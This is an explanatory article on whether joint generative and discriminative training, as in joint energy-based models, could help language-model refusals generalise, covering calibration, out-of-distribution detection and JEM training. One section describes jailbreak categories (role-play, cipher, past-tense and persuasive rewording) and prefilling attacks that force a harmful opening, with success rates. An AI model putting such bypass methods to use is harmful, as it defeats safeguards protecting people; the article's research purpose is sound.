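# Whether joint generative and discriminative training makes safety behaviour generalize

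## What it means to classify, to generate and to refuse

Joint generative and discriminative training teaches one neural network both to label inputs and to model their distribution. Researchers who tried it on images reported classifiers whose confidence was closer to their actual accuracy, and which detected unfamiliar inputs better than some earlier models did. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have a problem that looks related. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, but they often fail to refuse when a user words a request in a way the training examples did not cover. One proposed remedy is to tie refusal to the model's recognition of harm, in the hope that recognition generalises to new wordings better than a habit of refusing does. Whether the image results support this remedy at all depends partly on the meaning of "generative", which differs between the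 two literatures.

### Labels and inputs

In an example mailbox of 1,000 messages, 200 are spam. The word "prize" occurs in 90 of the spam messages and 10 of the genuine ones. Here the input x is only the fact that a message contains the word, and y is the label "spam". Four probabilities describe the mailbox.

| Quantity | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p(y\|x) | how often a message with "prize" is spam | 90/100 = 0.90 |
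| p(x) | how often a message contains "prize" at all | 100/1,000 = 0.10 |
| p(x,y) | how often a message contains "prize" and is spam | 90/1,000 = 0.09 |
| p(x\|y) | how often a spam message contains "prize" | 90/200 = 0.45 |

The joint probability is p(x,y) = p(y|x) · p(x) = 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09. Bayes' rule computes p(y|x) from p(x|y): p(y|x) = p(x|y) · p(y) / p(x) = 0.45 × 0.20 / 0.10, which is again 0.90.

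A discriminative model learns only p(y|x), while a generative model of inputs learns p(x) or p(x|y). *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026), a study of text classifiers, gives logistic regression as an example of a discriminative model. Naive Bayes, an old spam-filtering method that treats the words of a message as independent of one another, is a generative classifier. It calculates the message's probability under each label and uses Bayes' rule to pick a label.

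On ordinary mail the two kinds may agree almost everywhere. Now suppose a message arrives in Georgian, and the filter has only ever processed English. The discriminative model still has to divide its probability between "spam" and "genuine", and it may well put 0.97 on one of them. Nothing in p(y|x) can express that the message is strange. A good model of p(x) can, by giving the message a very low probability. Joint training aims to have both in one network, by adding a loss for the inputs to the usual classification loss. In logarithms the target is a plain sum:

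log p(x,y) = log p(x) + log p(y|x)

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues trained image classifiers on this sum in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019). Much of the optimism about the method comes from their "joint energy-based models".

### Confidence and calibration

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated classifier assigns a confidence of 0.9 to a large batch of predictions, about nine in ten of them are correct. An overconfident classifier is right less often than its confidence implies, and an underconfident one is right more often. In the university lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) considers overconfidence worse because it gives users a false sense of security.

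The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (|B| / N) · |acc(B) − conf(B)|

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 0.95, and 48 of those are correct, so accuracy is 0.80 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.70, and 28 are correct, so accuracy is also 0.70 and there is no gap. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap weighted by each group's share of the predictions, which is 0.60 × 0.15 + 0.40 × 0 = 0.09.

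Real evaluations usually use 15 equal bins, according to *Beyond ECE* (2026), and the number of bins affects the result. A more awkward weakness, noted in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026), is that a model with high accuracy can score well by being uniformly confident. A classifier that is right 96% of the time and assigns 0.97 confidence to every prediction has an ECE of 0.01, but its confidence is useless for finding the 4% it gets wrong. A low ECE on familiar data is also weak evidence of a low ECE on unfamiliar data. Valdenegro-Toro reproduces an experiment in which the ECE of several methods rose as the test images became more corrupted.

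How much calibration can improve depends on the initial classifier. Grathwohl and colleagues wrote in 2019 that classifiers had become more accurate but considerably less calibrated. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues found that the newest image models were among the best calibrated, especially those without convolutions, the sliding filters used in older image networks.

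### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the training data. For a network trained on photographs of cats and dogs, a fox or a house is out of distribution. Valdenegro-Toro notes that a dog of a breed missing from the training set is too. The dog is the harder case because it is close to the training examples.

A detector gives every input a score for strangeness and flags those above a threshold. The standard baseline, from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), scores an input as stranger when the classifier's highest class probability is lower. A generative model of inputs gives a more direct score, −log p(x), which grows as the input becomes less probable. This is the theoretical appeal of modelling inputs, though it is hard to fit a good density to data as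 complicated as photographs.

Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random positive case (here an unfamiliar input) above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose three familiar photographs get strangeness scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar ones get 0.5 and 0.9. The detector correctly orders five of the six possible pairs, all but 0.5 against 0.6, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

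A network can have a high AUROC and still fail on individual inputs, because AUROC averages over all pairs. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on pictures of clothing. The AUROC was 0.97, but the network labelled some of the clothes as digits with very little uncertainty. These errors may be tolerable for an average user, but they are worse when someone is searching for them, as people who attack language models do.

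### Refusal, jailbreaks and how to count them

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. Developers take a model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on harmful requests paired with short refusals ("I'm sorry…"), mixed with ordinary requests and helpful answers. Training a model to imitate written answers is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Many developers add a stage that rewards the answers people prefer, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) used SFT on Llama-3.1-8B, an open eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, with 5,000 illegal instructions and 30,000 helpful ones.

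A jailbreak is a prompt that disguises or wraps a harmful request so that a safety-trained model answers it. Wang and colleagues tried four kinds that their training data did not contain: role-play prompts like those that circulate online, prompts that set up a conversation in "cipher", requests rephrased in the past tense, and requests supported by persuasive arguments. In each case the user still wants something harmful and only the form is new, so these prompts are roughly comparable to the missing dog breed.

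Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, as scored by a judge, now usually another language model. The refusal-trained 8B model had an ASR of 3.5% on plain illegal instructions, 45.5% on role-play prompts, 50% on past-tense prompts, 58% on ciphers and 92% on persuasion. Adding data did not reliably help. A smaller training set, with 800 illegal and 2,500 helpful instructions, gave a higher ASR on past-tense prompts (66%) but lower rates on role-play, ciphers and persuasion. The larger set also had a higher proportion of helpful examples, so the number of refusals was not the only change. Figures from different papers are not directly comparable, because the judges and requests differ.

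Over-refusal is the opposite error, refusing harmless requests. Any evaluation has to measure it alongside ASR, because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) plots resistance to attacks against the compliance rate on test sets such as XSTest. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) varied the share of unsafe prompts in their training data. With unsafe prompts alone, ASR fell to zero, but over-refusal rose sharply and general usefulness dropped. A mix with 25% unsafe prompts gave the best balance.

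### Why refusals may not reach new wordings

Many different rules fit a set of refusal examples equally well. "Refuse if the answer would help someone do harm" is one. "Refuse if the request is short, blunt and mentions a crime" is another, and it may be easier to learn. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a trap of this type in the making of safety data: without added harmless look-alikes, the data would pair short task requests almost only with refusals, so that brevity itself would predict the right response. Wang and colleagues blame such "superficial shortcuts" for their results, and express the point with a bound from the theory of domain adaptation:

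test error ≤ training error + distance(training prompts, test prompts) + λ

The distance is between the model's internal representations of the two sets of prompts, and λ is an error that no training removes. Refusal training drives the training error close to zero but does not specifically reduce the distance. When Wang and colleagues plotted the model's internal representations, plain illegal requests formed a separate group, while disguised ones were mixed in with the helpful requests.

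They also argue that the model has latent safety knowledge that refusal training fails to bring out. When they sampled 64 answers to each prompt and took the best, ASR fell from 45.5% to 5% on role-play prompts and from 92% to 32% on persuasion prompts. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model that refused at random 5% of the time would refuse at least once in 64 tries about 96% of the time.

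A second weakness appears after the answer has begun. Language models write in tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word, and each token depends on those before it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained models with their base models, token by token, on harmful answers. The two differed mostly over the first few tokens. The paper calls this shallow safety alignment.

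"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" tested the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, on 330 harmful instructions. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, but only 2.1% when its answers were forced to open with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model has already learned from ordinary text that refusals tend to continue as refusals, so safety training need only supply the opening. The safety-trained version refused nearly everything in normal use, but when its answer was made to start with the first five tokens of a harmful one, it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and with forty tokens in 57%.

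The arithmetic shows how training can end up there. For a harmful answer h with first token h₁,

p(h | prompt) = p(h₁ | prompt) · p(rest of h | prompt, h₁)

If the first factor falls to zero, the whole product is zero, even if the second factor is still 1. Neither common form of training does much to reduce the second factor. People who write example answers don't start with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. RLHF scores only the model's own answers, and once these reliably open with a refusal, there are almost no harmful openings to penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts the rest of it well, so the later tokens produce small gradients and the model learns little from them. The proof assumes near-certain predictions, and the paper acknowledges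 that its measurements on two Llama models support only a weaker version of the claim.

Qi and colleagues worked with models from 2023 and 2024, but *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes shallowness as the known condition of current models. Training can reduce it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal, along with ordinary requests to preserve its usefulness. The success rate of attacks that forced the first five tokens of the answer then fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) likewise reports that training in stages extended the suppression of unsafe text well past the opening of the answer.

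Shallowness alone does not explain why rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense gets past a model's refusal, since nobody forces the opening of the response in that case. The shortcut account explains whether the model starts to refuse, and shallowness explains why little else prevents a harmful answer if it doesn't. Deeper refusal would still fail on persuasively worded requests if only blunt wording could trigger it.

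### Two senses of "generative"

People call language models generative because they write. In the classifier literature the word refers to modelling the inputs. Written out for a chatbot, where the prompt is the input, the two tasks are the two terms of one sum:

log p(prompt, response) = log p(prompt) + log p(response | prompt)

This has the same form as the sum for joint training above, with the prompt as x and the response as y. Generating an answer therefore corresponds to p(y|x), the *discriminative* term. In the older terminology, a model that learns only to answer well has had no generative training on its inputs.

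Supervised fine-tuning commonly leaves p(prompt) untrained. The conventional loss gives prompt tokens zero weight, so the model learns only from response tokens (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, 2025). *Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* (2026), which describes a scientific model, defends this as a way to avoid using capacity on "the marginal distribution of the inputs". The safety fine-tuning in *How I Aligned Your Model* also computes the loss only on the assistant's tokens.

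This contrast needs two qualifications. First, pre-training, the earlier stage on general text, computes its loss on every token, so a chatbot already has a model of text that includes things people might type as prompts, even though fine-tuning does not train that model further. Second, some developers do train on prompts later. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) also hides and predicts prompt tokens during fine-tuning. Chatterjee and colleagues weighted the loss on prompts and responses separately across five models and three datasets, and the conventional setting never had the best average score, though their benchmarks measured general ability and not safety.

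The closest thing to a safety test comes from Zhao and colleagues. They add a "mid-training" stage between pre-training and fine-tuning, in which the loss includes prompt tokens. The average attack success rate was 22.8% when they fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model directly on their reasoning data, and 7.5% when they used the same data for mid-training. Because the comparison changes the whole training stage, it doesn't show that modelling prompts caused the drop.

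Even a perfect model of p(prompt) would not be a harm detector, because harm is a property of a prompt's label, not its probability. A recipe request in an obscure dialect is improbable but harmless, and a blunt request for help with a common crime may be quite probable. A system that detects harm by modelling inputs would need something like p(prompt | harmful) and p(prompt | harmless), which would make it a generative classifier rather than a chatbot.

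### The proposal as four claims

The proposal concerns harm recognition, which is the model's own judgement that a request or an answer is harmful. Researchers read this judgement from the model's words, or they train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect it in the model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes text). Some researchers look in the activations for a harmfulness direction, which tracks whether content is harmful, and a separate refusal direction, which tracks whether the model will refuse. A related skill is safety verification, which is judging whether a given answer to a given prompt is safe. The argument for tying refusal to harm recognition consists of four claims, with the image results as its precedent.

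1. Joint training improves a classifier on unfamiliar inputs.
2. Language models recognize harm in unfamiliar prompts.
3. Training or intervention can make refusal follow that recognition.
4. The resulting refusals hold against new attacks.

The claim about classifiers supports the others only by analogy. Language models might detect harm in new wordings, and refuse accordingly, even if joint training had never helped an image classifier, and a large benefit for image classifiers would not show that a chatbot detects harm behind a persuasive argument. The three claims about language models depend more closely on each other. A model cannot refuse a disguised request on the grounds that it is harmful unless it detects the harm. The proposal addresses the case where the model detects the harm but answers anyway, because the connection between detection and refusal is faulty.

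Showing that a model resists new attacks requires separate evidence, even when its recognition of harm and its refusals agree on every known jailbreak. Once refusal depends on a harm signal, attackers have a reason to look for prompts that keep the signal low, and a test set assembled before the defence existed will contain few such prompts.

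## How one network is trained to do both

The joint energy-based model (JEM) of Grathwohl and colleagues has the same architecture and number of outputs as an ordinary image classifier, but its training also uses those outputs to model how probable each image is. In this section, "generative" refers to modelling inputs.

### From class scores to a density

A classifier with K classes turns an input x into K numbers called logits, one per class. If f(x)[y] is the logit of class y, the softmax function converts the logits into class probabilities:

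p(y|x) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)[y′])

A classifier's predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between its logits. Adding 4 to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the softmax. Classification therefore leaves the overall level of the logits free for each input, and a joint energy-based model (JEM) uses that level to represent p(x).

The construction comes from energy-based models. These define a density through an energy function E(x), which can be any function that gives one number per input:

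p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Low energy means high probability. The normalising constant Z is the integral of exp(−E(x)) over all possible inputs, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Grathwohl and colleagues took the energy of an image and label together to be the negative logit, −f(x)[y], which gives

p(x,y) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Z

Summing over the labels leaves the density of the image alone:

p(x) = Σ_y exp(f(x)[y]) / Z

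The log of the sum in the numerator is the log-sum-exp of the logits, LSE(x). So log p(x) = LSE(x) − log Z, and the energy of an image is −LSE(x). Dividing p(x,y) by p(x) cancels Z and gives the softmax formula, so the new interpretation doesn't change the classifier.

Suppose a two-class network gives one image the logits (5, 1) and another image the logits (1, −3). The gap is 4 in both cases, so the first class gets a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴) = 0.982 both times. The log-sum-exps are different:

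log(e⁵ + e¹) = 5.02
log(e¹ + e⁻³) = 1.02

Under the JEM interpretation, the first image has a density e⁴ (about 55) times that of the second, while a plain classifier gives the same output for both. Z cancels in this ratio, but calculating the density of a single image requires knowing Z.

In an ordinary classifier the factor of 55 means little, because the training loss doesn't reward any particular value of it. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p(y|x). When the logits are (5, 1) and the first class is correct, the gradient of this loss with respect to the logits is (−0.018, 0.018). The entries sum to zero, so the loss pushes the logits apart without pushing their common level up or down. The level still drifts, since all images share the same weights. The gradient of LSE(x) is (0.982, 0.018), which sums to 1, so a loss on p(x) does act on the common level and makes it carry information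 about the input.

### The training loop

JEM training maximises the sum log p(y|x) + log p(x). The first term is ordinary cross-entropy with the sign reversed. The second is much harder to maximise because it contains log Z. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, and Z is an integral over every possible combination of their values.

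Training only needs the gradient, though. Differentiating log Z gives the average of ∂LSE/∂θ over images drawn from the model's own distribution, where θ stands for the network's weights. Hence

∂ log p(x) / ∂θ = ∂LSE(x) / ∂θ − average over x′ ~ p(x′) of ∂LSE(x′) / ∂θ

Each update raises LSE at real images and lowers it at images that are probable under the current model. Without the lowering, the network could raise LSE everywhere and learn nothing about images. When the model's distribution matches the data's, the two effects cancel on average.

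To get the images x′, Grathwohl and colleagues used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It holds the weights fixed and changes the pixels. Each step moves an image in the direction that increases LSE and adds a little noise:

x′ ← x′ + 1 · ∂LSE(x′)/∂x′ + 0.01 · noise

with pixel values scaled to lie between −1 and 1. One update of the network then goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of labelled images, add faint noise to them and compute the cross-entropy.
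2. For each one, draw a starting image from a replay buffer, which stores 10,000 samples left over from earlier updates. With probability 5%, start from uniform random noise instead.
3. Run 20 SGLD steps on each starting image.
4. Compute the generative loss, LSE(sampled image) − LSE(real image), and add it to the cross-entropy.
5. Update the weights once and return the new samples to the buffer.

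The original paper's pseudocode prints the generative loss with the opposite sign to the version above, and implementing it literally would make real images less probable. The loss in a replication, Knopov's *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation* (2026), has the same sign as the version above.

The buffer saves time because samples that start from noise need many steps to resemble anything. Without it, Grathwohl and colleagues needed at least 80 steps per update for stable training; with it, they used 20. Each step takes about as much computation as one iteration of ordinary classifier training, so a JEM update still takes roughly twenty times as much as a classifier update. Grathwohl and colleagues claim "little overhead" in the abstract, but later describe energy-based training at this scale as "orders of magnitude" slower than training a classifier. Each model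 took about 36 hours to train on a single GPU.

The samples are also only rough approximations. In the version of SGLD with a convergence guarantee, the step size shrinks over time and determines the size of the noise. At the step size used here, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 1.4, enough to obscure an image whose pixels range from −1 to 1. Grathwohl and colleagues used 0.01 instead, so their procedure is closer to gradient ascent on LSE than to random sampling, and the gradient it supplies for p(x) is biased. They noticed a strange by-product on CIFAR-10, where recently started sampling chains almost always showed frogs and old ones almost always showed cars.

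This bias explains why it matters so much how the loss is written. The joint probability also equals p(x|y) · p(y), so maximising log p(x|y) + log p(y) is mathematically the same objective. But when Grathwohl and colleagues trained the same network this way, its CIFAR-10 accuracy was 30.1%, compared with 92.9% for their preferred version and 10% for guessing. This form has no cross-entropy term to directly compare the logits of different classes on the same image, so the network learns about labels only through the biased sampler. A smaller change, picking a class first and then sampling an image for it, produced nicer pictures but lowered accuracy to 91.2%.

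The successful version of joint training keeps the ordinary classification loss unchanged and adds an approximate generative loss. This is quite different from fitting a full model of images and using Bayes' rule to infer the labels.

### What JEM cost in accuracy and stability

On CIFAR-10 the JEM classified 92.9% of test images correctly, against 95.8% for a Wide-ResNet, the convolutional network it was based on. Most of this gap comes from removing batch normalisation, a component that rescales a network's activations using the other images in the batch. Grathwohl and colleagues removed it because they wanted each output to depend on a single image. That change alone lowered the classifier's accuracy to 93.6%. The generative loss accounts for the remaining 0.7 points.

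Results on the other datasets were similar. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the JEM reached 72.2% accuracy, compared with 74.2% for the same architecture without generative training. On SVHN, a dataset of house number photographs, the JEM scored 96.7%, about the same as the 96.6% of a classifier without batch normalisation. The JEM lost more accuracy when labels were scarce. With only 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, it scored 74.9% and the plain classifier 78.0%. A model of p(x) can also learn from unlabelled images, so in principle it should help most when labels are scarce, but adding the rest of the training set without labels did not improve accuracy.

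The JEM was a respectable image generator for its time. The common measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images inside a pretrained network; lower is better. The JEM scored 38.4 on CIFAR-10, while two dedicated image generators of the period scored about 25. FID depends heavily on the code that computes it. Grathwohl and colleagues list values of 48.9 and 107 for the same competing model, so small differences between papers mean little.

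Instability was the more serious problem. The models regularly diverged and had to be restarted with different settings. Occasionally a sample from the buffer had far higher energy than the rest and produced a gradient orders of magnitude too large. The researchers tried clipping the gradients, clipping the energies and skipping the unusual samples, but none of these stabilised training without hurting performance. Lowering the learning rate or doubling the number of sampling steps helped, but slowed learning. After a divergence, they usually went back to a saved checkpoint and continued with a different random seed.

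Knopov repeated the experiment with 40 sampling steps from the beginning and no restarts. The better of two standard runs reached 92.88% accuracy, almost exactly the original figure, with a somewhat worse FID of 44.46. Both runs later collapsed, as did two more with a modified sampler. All four collapses came between epochs 115 and 132, whereas the original schedule ran to 150. In the two runs with logs of the collapse, test accuracy fell to between 12% and 24% within a single epoch. LSE dropped to about −38 on the sampled images and barely moved on the real ones. This is consistent with a bad sample in the buffer, but Knopov did not save the records needed to prove it. The 92.88% figure comes from a checkpoint saved shortly before the collapse. JEM results therefore describe networks that someone stopped or rescued in time, and most published ones come from single runs.

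### Other ways to combine the two

*On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) compared logistic regression, which is discriminative, with naive Bayes, which is generative. Logistic regression has the lower error when data are plentiful. Naive Bayes can approach its own final error much faster, so it can be ahead on small training sets. This result is a common motivation for hybrids, but it concerns simple models, and the JEM trained on 4,000 labels gave the opposite result.

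Generative classifiers, which choose a label by Bayes' rule, can be more complex than naive Bayes. A modern form uses diffusion models, which generate data such as images by learning to remove noise. To classify an input, the method adds noise to it, uses the model to predict that noise under each possible class, and picks the class with the smallest error. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (d'Hondt, Kwolek and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to tables of records such as census and credit data, with 250 noise draws per row. It found that fitting the inputs better does not automatically separate the labels better. When one of its diffusion models, TabDiff, was trained on large tables, its combined score for generation rose from 0.32 to 0.90 between 500 and 8,000 passes through the data, while its combined score for prediction fell from 0.34 to 0.25. Both scores run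 from 0 for a trivial method to 1 for an ideal one.

Hybrids built on invertible networks avoid the unknown constant Z. An invertible network maps every image to a code of the same size and can map the code back without loss. If the codes follow a simple known distribution, the density of an image is the density of its code times a factor for how much the mapping stretches space at that point:

p(x) = p(code(x)) · |det ∂code/∂x|

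Normalizing flows compute the likelihood exactly, and training them needs no sampler, but every layer has to be invertible, which rules out most good classifier designs. In the comparison by Grathwohl and colleagues, two flow-based hybrids, Residual Flow and Glow, reached 70.3% and 67.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

A simpler idea is to blend the two losses with an adjustable weight. Lasserre, Bishop and Minka worked on principled hybrids of this general kind in 2006. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, applied a blend to JEMs, with a coefficient α that runs from 0 (only classification) to 1 (only modelling images):

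objective = α · r · log p(x) + (1 − α) · log p(y|x)

The factor r, the ratio between the sizes of the two gradients, is needed because those sizes can differ by orders of magnitude. The original JEM weights the two losses equally but has no such correction, so the influence of each loss depends on the network, the data and the stage of training. Of the eleven mixtures that Chang Ortega and colleagues trained, the intermediate ones agreed best with human judgements on all six of their visual benchmarks. Whether joint training produces a given benefit may well depend on the mixing weight, which most of the JEM papers fix in advance.

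A joint model of tables can also be built one column at a time, much as language models predict text token by token. By the chain rule, the probability of a row is the probability of the first column, times that of the second given the first, and so on, with the label last. Each factor is an ordinary prediction whose probabilities sum to 1, so there is no unknown Z. d'Hondt and colleagues built such generators from pretrained table predictors, and one of them, TabICL, was the best joint model in their study at all but the smallest computing budgets. However, it uses separately pretrained networks for numerical and categorical columns, and its training never adds a generative loss to a classifier as a JEM's does.

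### Better optimisers and better samplers

Later work on JEM mostly tried to close the gaps in accuracy and image quality. In *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models*, Yang, Su and Ji (2022) examined how LSE varies around a trained JEM. They found extremely sharp peaks, which they took as a sign of poor generalisation. Their method, SADA-JEM, makes two main changes.

One change is the optimiser. Sharpness-aware minimisation first shifts the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss most, computes the gradient at that worse point, and then applies it to the original weights. This favours solutions where the loss stays low in the whole neighbourhood. The other change concerns data augmentation, the random cropping and padding that helps a classifier cope with shifted images. JEM had used the altered images for both losses, so it learned to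 generate pictures with cropping and padding effects. SADA-JEM keeps the alterations for classification and trains p(x) on the original images:

log p(y | altered x) + log p(x)

With five sampling steps, SADA-JEM reached 95.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and an FID of 9.41. The fairest comparison is with an ordinary classifier trained with the same optimiser, which scored 97.2%. Yang and colleagues instead compare it with an ordinary classifier that scored 96.2%, which makes the loss of accuracy from joint training look small. The gap is larger on CIFAR-100, where the most accurate SADA-JEM scored 77.3%, the ordinary classifier 81.3% and the classifier with the same optimiser 83.4%. Going from five sampling steps to twenty raised SADA-JEM's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 96.1% but made its generated images worse, with an FID of 13.1.

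Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training*, dropped the noisy sampler. They start from an unrelated photograph and change it, without adding noise, until its LSE is high. The network then learns to tell these altered images from real ones. It gives an image x the probability σ(LSE(x)) of being real, where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. For the classification loss, they use adversarial training, first changing each training image slightly in a way chosen to make the classifier fail. Training can begin from an existing adversarially trained classifier, with batch normalisation frozen for the joint stage.

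The two-class loss stabilises training because it pushes LSE(x) up less on a real image as LSE(x) grows. The strength of the push is 1 − σ(LSE(x)). For the images in the earlier example, with log-sum-exps of 5.02 and 1.02, it is 0.007 and 0.265, so the loss barely pushes the first one any higher. In JEM the strength would be 1 for both, whatever their log-sum-exps. Yin and colleagues report that none of their runs diverged.

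On CIFAR-10, the method had an accuracy of 91.92% and an FID of 9.12. It was also the first energy-based hybrid to work well on full-sized photographs. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, its FID of 3.29 matched that of a strong dedicated generator, and its accuracy was 75.78%, down from 78.25% for the adversarially trained classifier from which training started. Accuracy fell more on CIFAR-100, from 72.16% to 65.76%.

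This stability has a theoretical drawback for anyone hoping to use p(x). Yin and colleagues prove that the ideal solution to their loss assigns the same energy to every real image. The network learns the support of the data, the region where real images occur, but not which of them are common or rare. Good pictures from such a network are therefore not evidence of a good density. Its training also uses a large collection of unrelated photographs, which JEM's does not.

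In *Your Classifier Can Do More*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept the SGLD sampler and added a third loss that brings the energies of attacked and unattacked images together. Their best classifier on CIFAR-10 had 90.39% accuracy and an FID of 27.42.

The CIFAR-10 figures below come from Grathwohl et al., Yang et al., and Yin et al. The networks differ in size and design, so the table is more useful for seeing the range of results than for ranking the methods.

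| Method | How it models images | Accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | it doesn't | 95.8% | – |
| Glow | invertible network | 67.6% | 48.9 |
| Residual Flow | invertible network | 70.3% | 46.4 |
| JEM, trained on p(x\|y) | energy, SGLD sampler | 30.1% | 61.8 |
| JEM | energy, SGLD sampler | 92.9% | 38.4 |
| SADA-JEM, 5 steps | energy, SGLD sampler | 95.5% | 9.41 |
| Dual adversarial training | energy, adversarial images | 91.92% | 9.12 |
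| EGC | diffusion | 95.9% | 3.30 |
| Joint Diffusion | diffusion with attached classifier | 96.4% | 6.4 |

The two diffusion hybrids, both from 2023, beat every energy-based method here on accuracy and image quality together. *Joint Flow Matching* (2026), which derives both the classifier and the generator from one learned flow, also describes poor samples and slow sampling as JEM's weak points. The JEM family is no longer the obvious choice for someone who just wants one network that classifies and generates. It is still the most useful family for judging how a generative loss affects a classifier, because the same network can be trained with or without that loss.

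### The same network with and without the generative loss

d'Hondt and colleagues made that comparison on 29 tabular datasets in November 2026. They used a small network with two hidden layers of 512 units and gave every version 2,000 updates. One version trained on cross-entropy alone. Another was a JEM with SGLD, adapted so that it could also sample categorical columns. A third, which they call JEM-ED, replaced the sampler with a loss named energy discrepancy.

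Energy discrepancy makes its comparison rows by disturbing real ones. It adds noise to a row, adds noise again to get several nearby candidates x⁻, and penalises the network when the candidates have lower energy than the original:

loss = log( w + average of exp(E(x) − E(x⁻)) )

The constant w keeps the estimate stable. All candidates can go through the network in parallel, and training needs no replay buffer or chain of sampling steps. On the large tables, JEM-ED with four candidates per row used about 108 times less training computation than the SGLD version with twenty steps.

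D'Hondt and colleagues graded the generated rows by training another classifier to tell them from real ones. The realism score is near 1 when the classifier can't tell them apart and near 0 when it easily can.

| | Accuracy, 5 large tables | Realism | Accuracy, 24 small tables | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 85.3% | – | 82.2% | – |
| JEM with SGLD | 82.7% | 0.10 | 83.2% | 0.48 |
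| JEM-ED | 85.4% | 0.16 | 82.9% | 0.59 |
| Real rows | – | 0.996 | – | 0.97 |

On small tables both JEMs were slightly more accurate than the plain classifier. D'Hondt and colleagues suggest that the generative loss acts as a regulariser, discouraging the network from memorising its training set. They used no early stopping, dropout or weight decay, so a standard regulariser might have produced the same gain. On large tables JEM-ED made no real difference to accuracy, and the SGLD version lowered it by 2.6 points.

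That loss may be because the SGLD network learned less at its lower learning rate. The plain classifier used a rate of 0.001, JEM-ED used 0.0005 and the SGLD version used 0.0001, all for the same number of updates. The learning rates don't explain the realism scores as easily. On the large tables, both JEMs generated rows that another classifier could easily spot as fake, but JEM-ED was as accurate as the plain network, so any effect the generative loss had on these classifiers didn't require a good model of the inputs.

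## Whether joint training makes confidence match accuracy

The claim that joint training fixes overconfidence began with one experiment. Grathwohl and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-100 with and without the generative loss and sorted its predictions into 20 confidence bins. They chose CIFAR-100 because good classifiers still made plenty of mistakes on it. Their paper shows the results as a chart, and *Stabilized Training of Joint Energy-based Models and Their Practical Applications* (Sustek, Sadhu et al., 2023) gives the expected calibration errors (ECEs) as 0.223 for the plain classifier and 0.049 for the jointly trained model (JEM).

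If a classifier is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, the plain network's average confidence was about 96.5%, while its accuracy was 74%. The JEM's accuracy was 72%, and its average confidence can't have been above about 77%. Someone who uses confidence to decide which cases to send to a human might accept two points less accuracy in return for confidence that matches accuracy more closely.

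The results on CIFAR-10 are less impressive. Grathwohl and colleagues report better calibration there too, but Sustek and colleagues quote ECEs of 0.027 for the plain network and 0.029 for the JEM. Both networks were more than 90% accurate, which left little overconfidence to remove.

### Where overconfidence comes from

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains that cross-entropy keeps rewarding confidence after the network has the right answers. If a two-class network already labels a training image correctly, with a gap of 4 between the logits, widening the gap to 8 cuts the loss from 0.018 to 0.0003, so training keeps widening it. The network also produces wide gaps on new images, and some of them favour the wrong class. In one CIFAR-100 run, the network's cross-entropy on test images rose late in training even as its test error fell from 29%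 to 27%.

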